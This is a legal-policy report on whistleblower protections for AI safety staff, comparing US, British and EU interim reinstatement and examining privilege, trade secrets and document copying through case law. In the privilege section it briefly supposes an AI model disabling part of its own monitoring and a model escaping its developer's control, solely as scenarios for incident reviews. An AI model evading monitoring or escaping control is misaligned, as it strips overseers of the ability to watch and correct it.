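The bill would probably carry over preliminary reinstatement from Sarbanes-Oxley, along with its defects. It would use the same complaint procedure, and Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills, lists reinstatement among the bill's remedies. An AI company could repeat the Chamber's argument that a law can adopt a procedure without the relief that goes with it. But the Labor Department has issued preliminary orders under Sarbanes-Oxley for two decades, and even Jacobs accepted that such an order creates a legal duty.

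Enforcement is the harder problem. The aviation law mentions only final orders when it gives courts power to enforce, and the bill appears to add nothing on the point. A dismissed engineer would therefore have two poor options at 180 days, when she could first go to court. If she went then, she would probably have no order from the department, which took far longer than that to issue orders for Bechtel and Gulden. She would have to ask the court for an ordinary preliminary injunction and show harm that money could not repair. If she stayed with the department, she might eventually win an order that the company could ignore.

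Double back pay would make ignoring a reinstatement order more expensive. If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and found no other work, each year of refusal would add $600,000 to the company's bill, compared with $300,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the company would owe this only if she won, and a developer that expects to settle might accept the risk. Congress could solve most of the problem by copying the enforcement clause from the truck drivers' law.

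Copying that clause would not resolve the issue that decided Leval's vote. Before the department could force a developer to reinstate an engineer, it would have to tell the company at least the substance of what her colleagues had told investigators. In a small safety team, that could identify the witnesses.

### Britain: a strict test, then full pay

Under sections 128 to 132 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a British employee who claims that her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing can ask an employment tribunal for interim relief without waiting for an agency. She must apply within seven days of the end of her employment, and the tribunal cannot extend the deadline. The Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the tribunals' presidents that took effect in June, explains the rest of the process.

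The tribunal must hear the application as soon as practicable after giving the parties at least seven days' notice. A single judge normally holds the hearing by video and allows three hours: one to read the documents, half an hour for each side's arguments, and one to reach and explain a decision. Witnesses almost never give evidence. Mondaq's *Interim Relief On The Rise* mentions a hearing that took place about 14 days after the dismissal. Bechtel, by contrast, waited more than 16 months for an order he could not enforce.

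To get relief this quickly, the employee must meet a demanding test. The judge must think it "likely" that she will win at the final hearing, which tribunals since a 1978 case have taken to mean a "pretty good chance of success". The presidents describe the standard as nearer to certainty than to mere probability, so a judge who puts her chances at 55 percent should refuse relief. She must meet this standard on every disputed element of the claim, including whether she was an employee and whether the law protects her report.

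A whistleblower must also prove more at the final hearing in Britain than in California. BCLP's *Whistleblowing* (2026) reports a recent UK Supreme Court ruling that an employee challenging her dismissal must show that whistleblowing was the sole or principal reason for it. A California employee need only show that retaliation contributed. Suppose an evaluator at an AI company in London reports a dangerous model and loses her job a month later, in cuts the company had planned for some time. The presidents find it difficult to see how such an applicant could succeed without clear evidence that the employer's reason was false.

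When the two sides dispute the facts, a judge deciding on interim relief must still weigh the available evidence. Otherwise any employer could defeat an application by contradicting it. Wilson (2026), in *Whistleblowing and interim relief*, describes the case of Brandon Duffy, a hotel food and beverage worker who said he had warned his manager that open fire doors put guests and staff at risk. The hotel dismissed him three days later and claimed to have made the decision before the warning. A tribunal refused him interim relief because the facts were disputed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case back, holding that the judge should have weighed the material available, including a voice recording.

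If the employee succeeds, the judge asks whether the employer will take her back, in her old job or an equivalent one. The employer can refuse, but if it does, or if it doesn't attend, the judge orders it to keep paying her until the case ends, and she doesn't have to work.

### How often do British employees ask, and how often do they win?

Until recently, tribunals across Great Britain received perhaps 20 applications a year. The presidents now report that most individual offices receive about that many every month. If only five offices did so, the total would be 1,200 a year. The presidents state in their guidance that most applications fail, and employers' lawyers give the same impression. Neither gives the number of orders granted, so the success rate can't be calculated from these sources.

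The presidents note that many of the new applications appear to involve AI and come with far more paperwork. BCLP's *From Twenty A Year To Twenty A Month* (2026) suggests that AI has removed some of the obstacles that used to deter people, such as not knowing about the remedy or having to prepare so much in so short a time. AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because lawyers noticed an increase well before chatbots became common. Pinsent Masons' *Rise in interim relief applications ‘a concern’* (2021) cited a 41 percent rise during 2019 in published decisions mentioning interim relief. A decision can mention the remedy without anyone having applied for it, so this is weak evidence of how much applications increased.

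A strict test has therefore not kept weak applications away. Filing costs the applicant little, and even a hopeless application forces the employer to prepare a defense within days. Tribunals also postpone other people's hearings to make room for these applications. BCLP's *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2026) put the open caseload in England and Wales at 68,192 in January 2026, up from 45,751 a year earlier. California's lower threshold gives weak claims a better chance, but an employee there would usually need a lawyer, and lawyers have reason to turn down cases that will not pay.

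The backlog also makes a successful application more valuable. BCLP puts the wait for a final hearing at one to four years after dismissal, and Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics* reports hearings already listed for 2030. An engineer on £150,000 a year could receive between £150,000 and £600,000 in salary while she waited. She keeps the money even if she loses, as Legal 500's *Interim Relief Applications Are On The Rise* (2026) explains. This is the main justification for the strict test, since a judge who wrongly grants relief after a three-hour hearing cannot later order the employee to repay the salary.

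According to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), the UK government is consulting until 8 January 2027 on whether to extend the deadline for applying from 7 days to 14. The current limit forces an employee to sue before she has finished an internal appeal, and sometimes before she has found a lawyer. A longer deadline would probably lead to more applications, but it might also improve their quality.

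### The European duty

Article 21(6) of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to give whistleblowers access to remedies against retaliation, including "interim relief pending the resolution of legal proceedings", in accordance with national law. It sets no deadline or standard of proof, and does not specify whether the employee returns to work or is only put back on the payroll. The directive's preamble justifies interim relief on the grounds that a dismissal can be hard to reverse after a long delay and can ruin a person financially.

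Ireland already had a version of the British system. An employee dismissed for a protected disclosure has 21 days, three times as long as in Britain, to apply to the Circuit Court. She must show that there are likely to be "substantial grounds" for contending that the dismissal resulted wholly or mainly from her report, which is easier than showing that she will probably win. When Ireland implemented the directive, from January 2023, it extended interim relief to retaliation short of dismissal, such as demotion.

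Ireland's wider record on whistleblower claims suggests some caution about granting interim relief freely. *The Penalisation Paradox* (2026), by Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises employers, counted 115 claims of retaliation short of dismissal that reached a hearing in 2025 and 2026. Only two succeeded, even though employers now have to disprove the link between the report and the alleged retaliation. If judges had granted interim relief freely in those cases, most of the money would have gone to people who later lost. But the count leaves out dismissals, where interim relief matters most, and employers may settle the strongest claims before a hearing.

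France uses an existing summary procedure in its labor courts, in which a judge can order urgent measures before the main case. Its highest court ruled in February 2023 that the judge must examine whether the facts point to retaliation and whether the employer has rebutted them, even when the parties seriously dispute the matter. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled much the same way in Duffy's case. A 2022 French law also allows a judge to make the employer advance money for the whistleblower's legal costs, or for her living expenses if her finances have seriously worsened. The judge can let her keep the advance whatever the outcome.

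Article 21(6) also covers contractors, who have no job to return to. Many AI safety researchers are contractors, according to the German publication Digital Magazin. An interim order for a freelance red-teamer would have to keep her contract in force or replace the fees. British interim relief is open only to employees.

| | US preliminary reinstatement | British interim relief | EU directive, Article 21(6) |
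|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 days by statute; 16 to 20 months for Bechtel and Gulden | Hearing within weeks of dismissal | Set by national law |
| Threshold | Reasonable cause | "Pretty good chance of success" | Set by national law; "substantial grounds" in Ireland |
| Who pays for a mistaken order | The employer, if it obeys | The employer | Set by national law; in France, the judge can let the employee keep an advance |
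| Work or payroll | Work, with pay alone as a possible substitute | Payroll, unless the employer agrees to take her back | Set by national law |

The American procedure has a low threshold for relief, but its orders are hard to enforce. Britain sets a high threshold, and the employer never recovers the payments it makes. SB 53 combines the low American threshold with an order that stays in force during an appeal, which makes it stronger on paper than either system.

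### Return to work, or only to the payroll?

An order to reinstate a financial officer gives him back his office and access to the accounts. An engineer who tests frontier models may need access to unreleased systems, and a security engineer may hold credentials that protect the weights. The developer will argue that it cannot give such access to someone who is suing it. Part of this concern is serious, because a company cannot recall weights once someone has copied them. But a developer can also easily accuse anyone who has reported a danger of being a security risk.

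American judges have already heard a milder form of this argument. WilmerHale's *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblowers Receive Reinstatement Prior to Full Hearings by Department of Labor* told employers that the department's judges could suspend a reinstatement if the whistleblower posed a security risk. Competitive Technologies made that claim about Bechtel and Jacques, but only after the department had ordered their return. The administrative law judge treated it as one factor to weigh, not as an automatic reason to suspend the order. Timing would be a good test of an AI company's claim too. If the company left the engineer's access untouched until she made her report, a judge should ask whether anything besides the report had made her a risk.

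The same judge accepted that a company could comply by paying the two men without letting them back, which Labor Department case law calls "economic reinstatement". In the department's view, an employer cannot recover this pay if it later wins. For the engineer in the earlier examples, the arrangement would cost $800,000 a year in salary and shares, or 0.16 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer that SB 53 counts as "large". That is a low price for removing the person who keeps reporting that tests are missing. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in the Tennessee case that money can make up for the employee's losses, but this overlooks what the public loses when nobody does her job.

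A judge can often order something between full access and no work at all. The review board suggested in Welch's case that the bank could use his skills in another role while the litigation continued. Evaluators usually test a model by sending it prompts through an interface, so they don't need to be able to copy its weights. A developer could let the engineer run her tests that way, log what she does, and require a second person for anything more sensitive. This works less well for the security engineer, whose job is to guard the weights. Ordering only that she be paid until trial may be fairer.

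Some employees would rather be paid than return to work. In one Sarbanes-Oxley case against Washington Mutual, a judge agreed that a dismissed employee could reasonably refuse to return to managers who still denied having done anything wrong, and awarded her $642,941 for future losses instead. But if the engineer is paid to stay at home, she probably cannot take a job with a competing AI developer while she remains an employee, so she may spend a year or more away from the technology she knows how to test. If she has no duties, the company could also argue that she is no longer "responsible for" assessing risk, and so no longer a covered employee under SB 53. An order that puts her only on the payroll should therefore state that she keeps that status.

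## How do legal privilege and trade secrecy limit what may be disclosed?

An employee can get reinstatement and back pay only if the law protects her report, and a company can contest that protection by arguing that she had no right to disclose the information. The San Francisco engineer may have discussed the skipped biological weapons test with the company's lawyers, and details of how the company tests its models may be among its most valuable secrets.

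### Conversations are privileged, facts are not

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence if their purpose was to get legal advice. A company can be a client, so courts have had to decide which employees' communications it covers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's general counsel had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, even those from staff too junior to direct the company's response. But it added that the privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts, so the authorities could still ask a manager whether he had paid anyone.

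The engineer can therefore tell the Attorney General that the company skipped the test, because she knows this from her own work. Telling a company lawyer about the skipped test does not make that fact privileged, and forwarding a test log to the legal department does not make the log privileged. Her report becomes risky if she adds that the general counsel advised managers to skip the test, because that would reveal legal advice.

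The privilege belongs to the company. Its lawyers usually start an interview by warning the employee that they represent only the company and that only the company can decide to reveal the conversation. An employee could easily take this as an order never to mention the subject again, though the warning covers only the conversation.

The other part of legal privilege, work-product protection, covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare, mainly for expected lawsuits. This protection is weaker for facts than for lawyers' opinions. In federal court, an opponent can obtain a witness's statement to the company's lawyers by showing that it has a substantial need for the statement and cannot reasonably get the same information elsewhere, for instance because the witness has died. Courts almost never order a lawyer to hand over private opinions about a case.

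Both rules limit what a court can use as evidence, but they don't in themselves forbid an employee to speak. Her duty to keep legal advice confidential comes mainly from her contract and company policy. Whether the company may punish her for breaching that duty depends on the whistleblower law she relies on.

### When lawyers run the incident review

Suppose a model disables part of its own monitoring. The developer's general counsel hires a law firm, which hires security consultants to find out what happened, and the consultants send the firm a report marked "privileged". Even if the label is justified, the privilege protects only the report, not what the engineers saw. But the report may be the only document that gives a full account of what happened.

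In *D.I. Chadbourne, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that when an employer has several reasons for requiring a report from an employee, the dominant one determines whether the report is privileged. A report that a developer required mainly to repair its monitoring should therefore not be privileged. This is hard to prove because the same court held in *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009) that a judge generally cannot read a document to decide whether it is privileged. The judge has to rely on evidence about who commissioned the report, why, and who received it.

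A federal case about the bank Capital One shows how evidence of a business purpose can defeat a company's claim to withhold a report. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank in 2019, its law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate. The bank already had Mandiant on retainer for the same kind of work. It first paid for the investigation from a business budget, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because it would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The retailer Target ran two investigations after its own data breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to inform its lawyers. In 2015 a court let it withhold most of the second.

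SB 53 may make it difficult for large developers to claim privilege for incident reviews. It requires them to publish and follow frameworks that describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer commits to a review in its framework, it must carry out that review even if nobody sues, which suggests that the review's dominant purpose is safety.

A federal appeals court has rejected similar reasoning. Harry Barko, a whistleblower who accused the military contractor KBR of fraud in Iraq, asked for the company's internal investigation reports. A trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over because defense contracting rules had required the investigation. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed that decision in 2014, holding that privilege applied if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The Ninth Circuit requires legal advice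 to be the primary purpose. The engineer would therefore have a better chance of seeing the report in a state or federal court in California than in Washington, D.C.

Companies also can't use privilege to avoid the publication duties in California's SB 53. The law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it does not list privilege as a ground for redaction. A developer need not publish its lawyers' advice, but it cannot leave out the required summary of a risk assessment because lawyers supervised the work. It must also report an incident to the state even if lawyers led the review. Illinois will require companies to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

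### Which laws exclude secret information?

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, excludes both privileged communications and trade secrets. Under subdivision (g), in FindLaw's copy, the section does not apply to company policies that implement the confidentiality of the lawyer-client privilege, or to an employer's action against an employee who violates that confidentiality. The subdivision's last words, "or trade secret information", fit the sentence awkwardly, but California's utilities regulator reads them broadly. Its guide *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, in a copy archived in 2019, warns that the law does not protect private-sector employees whose disclosures reveal a trade secret.

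SB 53 contains no such exclusion. Subdivision (g) is limited to "This section", meaning section 1102.5, while SB 53's whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1. California's legislators have repeated the exclusion in other statutes when they wanted it. A law protecting county patients' rights advocates, published by Counsel Stack, uses nearly the same words. Section 232.5 of Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, on employees who discuss their working conditions, has its own exception for trade secrets and privileged information.

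Section 1107.1 keeps section 1102.5 in force, including subdivision (g), and a company could cite this in response. But preserving a law does not extend its exceptions to a different one. SB 53 also protects secrets after an employee reports them. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets before passing the reports to other agencies. Legislators had less need to exclude trade secrets from the reports because the Attorney General would receive them in confidence.

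The argument is weaker for privileged material. Courts protect the privilege strongly and are unlikely to read a statute's silence as abolishing it. If a covered employee sent the Attorney General a lawyer's memo, the company would almost certainly keep its right to exclude the memo from evidence. It is unclear whether the company could also dismiss her for sending it. Section 1107.1 favors her because it protects "disclosing information" without an exception, but a court might assume legislators never meant to cover legal advice. She can avoid the problem by describing the facts herself and leaving out the memo.

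The difference between sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 matters most to employees outside the safety team. A product manager who is not a covered employee must rely on section 1102.5 for protection if she reports that the company broke its safety framework. If her report to a state agency includes confidential test results, the company can argue that she revealed a trade secret and lost her protection. An evaluator who sends the same results to the Attorney General under section 1107.1 does not face that trade secret exclusion. Both should be safer if they report internally to a manager who already has access to the information.

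In Illinois, the privilege exclusion affects covered employees too. SB 315's whistleblower section does not mention privilege, but employees cannot sue under SB 315 and must sue under the state's Whistleblower Act instead. Section 35 of that act excludes disclosures "that would constitute a violation of the attorney-client privilege". *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect in January 2025, amended much of the act but did not change section 35, and neither does SB 315. Section 35 does not exclude disclosures of trade secrets.

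Neither the federal bill nor section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft mentions privilege or trade secrets. Both protect only a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that revealing a privileged memo was unlawful. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same phrase, so courts could draw on earlier cases.

The rules on outside auditors have a similar gap. SB 315 gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work and lets developers impose security measures to protect trade secrets, but doesn't mention privilege. A developer might refuse to show an auditor a lawyer-led incident review, fearing that sharing it would waive the privilege and let people who sue the company demand it. The draft would require auditors to report any material limit on their access, so the federal official who receives the audit would learn of this refusal, but the public might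 not.

Article 3(3) of the EU Whistleblower Directive leaves in place EU and national rules protecting legal professional privilege, which the preamble describes as covering confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. The result varies by country, especially for lawyers employed by a company. In 2010 the EU's highest court held that their communications with the company are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. The directive is much more permissive about trade secrets, and Article 21(7) treats disclosing one as lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions.

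Britain's exclusion is narrower than those of California and Illinois. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker loses protection for revealing privileged information only if she received it in the course of obtaining legal advice. The exclusion therefore covers lawyers and the managers they advise, but not necessarily an engineer who came across the same information in another way.

| Law or proposal | Privileged information | Trade secrets | Agreements not to report |
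|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Excluded | Excluded | Bans restrictive rules and policies |
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Not mentioned | No exclusion | Bans restrictive contracts for covered employees |
| SB 315 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act | Excluded if the employee sues | No exclusion | SB 315 bans restrictive contracts for covered employees |
| Federal bill and section 113 of the House draft | Not mentioned; act must be "lawful" | Not mentioned; act must be "lawful" | Employees cannot waive their rights by contract |
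| EU Whistleblower Directive | Left to EU and national law | Disclosure lawful if the report meets the conditions | Employees cannot waive their rights by contract |

### Exceptions for crime, fraud and danger to life

Privilege does not cover communications in which a client uses a lawyer's services to commit or plan a crime or fraud. If a company asks its lawyers to defend it over a false statement it has already made, that conversation is still privileged, but a conversation in which it asks them to help write the false statement may not be.

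A developer that ignores its safety framework faces a civil penalty under SB 53, but the violation is not in itself a crime, so a memo advising managers on skipping a test would not normally fall within the crime-fraud exception. A memo that helped the company mislead investors or regulators about the test might. The employee would have to offer initial evidence of the fraud without using the memo. Federal judges can read the disputed document privately once they have some reason to suspect fraud, but California judges have much less freedom to do so.

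Section 956.5 of California's Evidence Code makes a separate exception to the privilege when a lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. A customer's plan to make a biological weapon with a model could meet that test. A model's escape from its developer's control probably would not, because a model cannot commit a crime. SB 53 deals with this problem by covering conduct that would be a crime "if committed by a human", a phrase the Evidence Code lacks. The exception also depends on the lawyer's belief, so it does not help an engineer whose company's lawyers are unconcerned.

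Lawyers in Illinois have more freedom. Their professional rules, like the American Bar Association's model rules, allow them to reveal confidential information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if no crime is involved. But a lawyer would have trouble calling a harm reasonably certain when experts disagree about how likely it is.

### Can a company's own lawyer be a whistleblower?

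In-house lawyers often know more about a safety failure than anyone except the engineers involved, but they owe the company a duty of confidentiality that other employees don't have. SB 53 does not exclude lawyers, so an in-house lawyer who assesses incidents for a frontier developer might count as a covered employee.

The result can be harsh for in-house lawyers, as a case in Illinois shows. Roger Balla was the general counsel of Gambro, a company that sold kidney dialysis equipment. He told its president that a shipment of dialyzers did not meet federal standards and that he would do whatever was necessary to stop their sale. Gambro dismissed him, and he reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized it. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let him sue for wrongful dismissal. It reasoned that lawyers already have a professional duty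 to protect the public, so they don't need the incentive of a lawsuit, and that allowing such claims would make companies less candid with their lawyers. The first argument depends on people doing their duty whatever the consequences for them, but whistleblower law exists because they often don't.

California's Supreme Court took a different view in *General Dynamics Corp. v. Superior Court* (1994). Andrew Rose had been a lawyer at the defense company for 14 years when it dismissed him. He said the real reasons included that he had led an investigation into employees' drug use and advised that the company's pay policy might be illegal. The court held that in-house lawyers can sue if they are dismissed for obeying a mandatory professional rule. They can also sue if they are dismissed for conduct that would let a non-lawyer employee sue, but only if a statute or professional rule specifically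 allows them to reveal the confidence.

The court also required lawyers to prove their cases without breaching privilege. Judges can seal documents, restrict the use of testimony or hear evidence in private, but they must dismiss the claim if these measures are not enough. A lawyer at an AI company who warned only her managers would not need permission to reveal a confidence, because they are part of the client. She might still struggle to prove what she had told them. A 2001 California appeals decision lets such a lawyer share relevant confidences with her own attorney, so she can at least get advice about bringing a claim.

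Federal law has been more favorable to such lawyers. Sanford Wadler was the general counsel of Bio-Rad, a California company that makes laboratory equipment, for nearly 25 years. In February 2013 he told the board's audit committee that he suspected the company had paid bribes in China. Bio-Rad dismissed him that June, citing his performance and behavior. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California law, and shortly before trial Bio-Rad asked the judge to exclude almost all the evidence drawn from what he had learned as its lawyer.

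In December 2016, Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero refused Bio-Rad's request to exclude privileged evidence from Wadler's case. He held that federal rules issued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which allow lawyers to reveal some confidences to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), overrode California's stricter professional rules. Bio-Rad had also revealed much of the information in answering Wadler's complaint. At trial, the company relied on a critical performance review dated April 2013, but the file's metadata showed that Bio-Rad's chief executive had created it in July, after dismissing Wadler. The jury awarded Wadler $2.96 million in lost pay, which Dodd-Frank doubled, and $5 million in punitive damages.

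The Ninth Circuit cut Wadler's award in 2019. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that Dodd-Frank protects only people who report to the SEC, so he lost the doubling of his back pay. The Ninth Circuit also set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had misstated the law to the jury. But it upheld the verdict under California law, leaving Wadler nearly $8 million.

A lawyer at an AI developer could not simply do what Wadler did, because Spero relied on SEC rules written for lawyers, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has an equivalent. A federal court could still decide that the bill's ban on retaliation implies that lawyers may use confidential evidence to prove their claims. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit allowed two in-house lawyers to sue under Sarbanes-Oxley, reasoning that judges could protect confidences during the case.

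### Reporting a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what a safety team handles could qualify, including training methods, unreleased test results and descriptions of how safeguards can fail. A company can sue someone who reveals its trade secrets, and some disclosures are crimes.

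Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code has given people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employee who sues for retaliation can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if any filing that contains it is under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants, so an outside red-teamer can rely on it even though SB 53 does not protect her job.

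But the immunity covers only reports of a "suspected violation of law". The engineer qualifies if she tells the Attorney General that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, because that would breach SB 53. If she reports a lawful test she considers dangerous, she cannot count on immunity. She might argue that a lawsuit over a report protected by section 1107.1 would itself be retaliation, but no court has settled this.

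The immunity also does not cover claims for breach of contract or stop an employer from dismissing someone, so an employee needs separate protection against retaliation. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or in a policy that the agreements refer to. An employer that leaves it out loses only the right to claim extra damages and legal fees if it sues that employee over a trade secret.

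### Agreements that forbid reporting

One clause of SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that block covered employees' reports, so it applies even to agreements that employees signed before the law took effect. A second clause forbids contracts that block reports protected under section 1102.5. Unlike the first clause, it adopts that section's limits, so it does not stop a company from forbidding disclosures of privileged information or trade secrets that section 1102.5 does not protect.

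A developer can still use a contract to stop employees from talking to journalists, because neither clause covers reports to the press. Former employees, whom SB 53 does not mention, may not be able to rely on either clause. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defense contract required absolute secrecy about a model, the developer could argue that the contract overrode an employee's right to report the model's dangers to the state.

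SB 53 sets no fine for using a contract it forbids, so an employee would have to sue. Few people will pay a lawyer to challenge a clause that the company has not yet used against them, even if the clause has already kept them silent.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC applied the rule to KBR, the company Barko had accused of fraud. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had carried out the threat, but KBR agreed to pay $130,000. A company that refers an AI incident to its lawyers could make witnesses sign a similar statement.

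In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the company required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for successful tips. They also objected to non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

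The complaint alleged conduct similar to what the SEC had already penalized, though it does not prove that OpenAI broke the rule. OpenAI's private ownership would not have been a defense, since the SEC had fined a private energy company $225,000 in 2023 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The rule does little for AI safety, however, because it protects only reports about securities law. An employee could use it to report that a company had misled investors about safety tests, but not to report the danger itself.

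The federal bill would cover the danger, but its rule on contracts is weaker than the SEC's. Employees could not waive their rights by contract, so a restrictive clause would be useless against someone who knows the law, but companies could still include one. AIWI and CARMA describe the bill as stopping an employer from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement after a protected disclosure, and propose to forbid employers to impede or restrict people beforehand. Their version would help employees who believe such a clause and never make a report.

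### Would a wider exception help?

The case for a strong privilege is that companies obey the law better when they can ask lawyers frank questions. If any employee could send the lawyers' answers to a regulator, managers might stop asking in writing, and engineers might tell the lawyers less about what went wrong. This concern has some weight in AI because the rules are new, and a developer that avoids asking for advice on what counts as a "critical safety incident" is more likely to get it wrong.

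The opposing argument is that companies can use lawyers to hide what their own researchers have found. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that American tobacco companies had done this for decades, letting lawyers direct scientific research and then claiming privilege over the results. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied the crime-fraud exception and ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted findings. Judges rejected the privilege claims in both cases, but only after public authorities had sued, and an individual employee could rarely afford such a lawsuit.

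Legal privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, which already resolves most of the conflict between privilege and disclosure. An engineer who saw a model fail can report the failure without revealing anything a lawyer wrote. After defective ignition switches in General Motors cars caused many deaths, the company's lawyers interviewed more than 200 people. A judge allowed GM to keep the interview notes private even though it had given the lawyers' findings to Congress and regulators.

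The distinction does not help an employee who knows of a danger only from a privileged document. A project manager might learn from a lawyer's memo that a model had given detailed help with a weapon. She did not run the test, so she cannot describe the result without revealing what the lawyer wrote. A general exception for safety information would protect her, but it would also cover the legal analysis in the same memo, and the company's lawyers would write later memos more cautiously.

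A narrower rule would do less damage. Legislators could state that test results and the facts of an incident do not become privileged merely because a lawyer requested, received or summarized them, and could protect employees who give those facts to a regulator in confidence. They could also state that such a report does not waive the company's privilege in other lawsuits. The project manager could then report what the model did, while the lawyer's advice about the company's liability would stay confidential. Managers would still have reason to seek legal advice, since the rule would expose only facts that the law already treats as unprivileged.

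## May an employee copy company files, or use a lawsuit to obtain them?

The San Francisco engineer can describe a skipped test without revealing anything a lawyer wrote, but a judge or an official may want more evidence than her word. She could copy documents before she loses access to them, or sue and demand them in discovery. Companies object to copying because the employee alone decides what to take. A judge can refuse her discovery requests, but companies worry that a weak claim could still expose their records or cost so much to answer that they settle.

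### How courts judge copying

SB 53 does not settle whether an employee may copy files. The text published by Counsel Stack protects "disclosing information" to the listed recipients and does not mention taking or keeping documents. A court would probably turn to older discrimination and fraud cases, in which judges asked how the employee got the documents, how many she took, how relevant they were and who received them.

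Joyce Quinlan was executive director of human resources at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright when it promoted a less experienced man to be her supervisor. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), she consulted lawyers and then, without telling them, copied more than 1,800 pages from files her job allowed her to see. Some contained colleagues' Social Security numbers and salaries. She gave the copies to her lawyers and sued for sex discrimination. The law firm Ogletree notes that the company did nothing about the copying at first. It fired her after her lawyers questioned her supervisor under oath about his performance evaluation, which she had also copied.

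The court held that Curtiss-Wright could lawfully fire Quinlan for copying the evaluation, but not for her lawyers' use of it in the case. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court reinstates jury verdict on retaliation claim* reports that the court found enough evidence to restore the jury's verdict for her. Greco, who writes for employers, quotes Justice Barry Albin's dissent, in which he called the distinction "hair-splitting" and warned that "employee theft may actually pay". The distinction is hard to apply because an employer often learns of the copying and the use at the same moment. In Quinlan's case, though, the company's earlier inaction gave the jury some reason to think that the use prompted the firing.

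Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them customers' claim files. She admitted that she had nothing to support the pay claim; the files were meant to jog her memory of how her supervisor had retaliated against her. Her employer fired her for breaching its privacy policy, and the Sixth Circuit upheld her dismissal in *Niswander v. The Cincinnati Ins. Co* (2008).

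The Sixth Circuit listed six factors: how the employee obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating the policy. Niswander could have written notes of the incidents instead. The court said its analysis would have been different if the files had supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did.

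Two earlier cases show how much the first factor can matter. A manager at Monsanto found documents on his company computer that seemed to describe a plan to push out older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and in 1998 a federal appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead. An employee of McDonnell Douglas Helicopter lost his case. He had searched his supervisor's desk on the night he was refused a promotion, copied a file marked "personal/sensitive" and shown it to a colleague.

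The case most likely to worry an AI employee comes from the federal appeals court that covers California. Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at a military technology company and suspected it of hiding inventions that the government had a right to use. After learning that she would lose her job in a reorganization, she copied almost 11 gigabytes of data. She looked only at file names, and testified that when something seemed relevant, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The copied files included lawyers' communications, other contractors' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

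In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in excusing whistleblowers who break confidentiality agreements, but did not decide whether to do so. It said any such excuse would cover only documents whose removal was "reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim, and Cafasso had not tried to show that for particular documents. The court upheld the company's victory on its contract claim and an order that she pay some of its legal fees.

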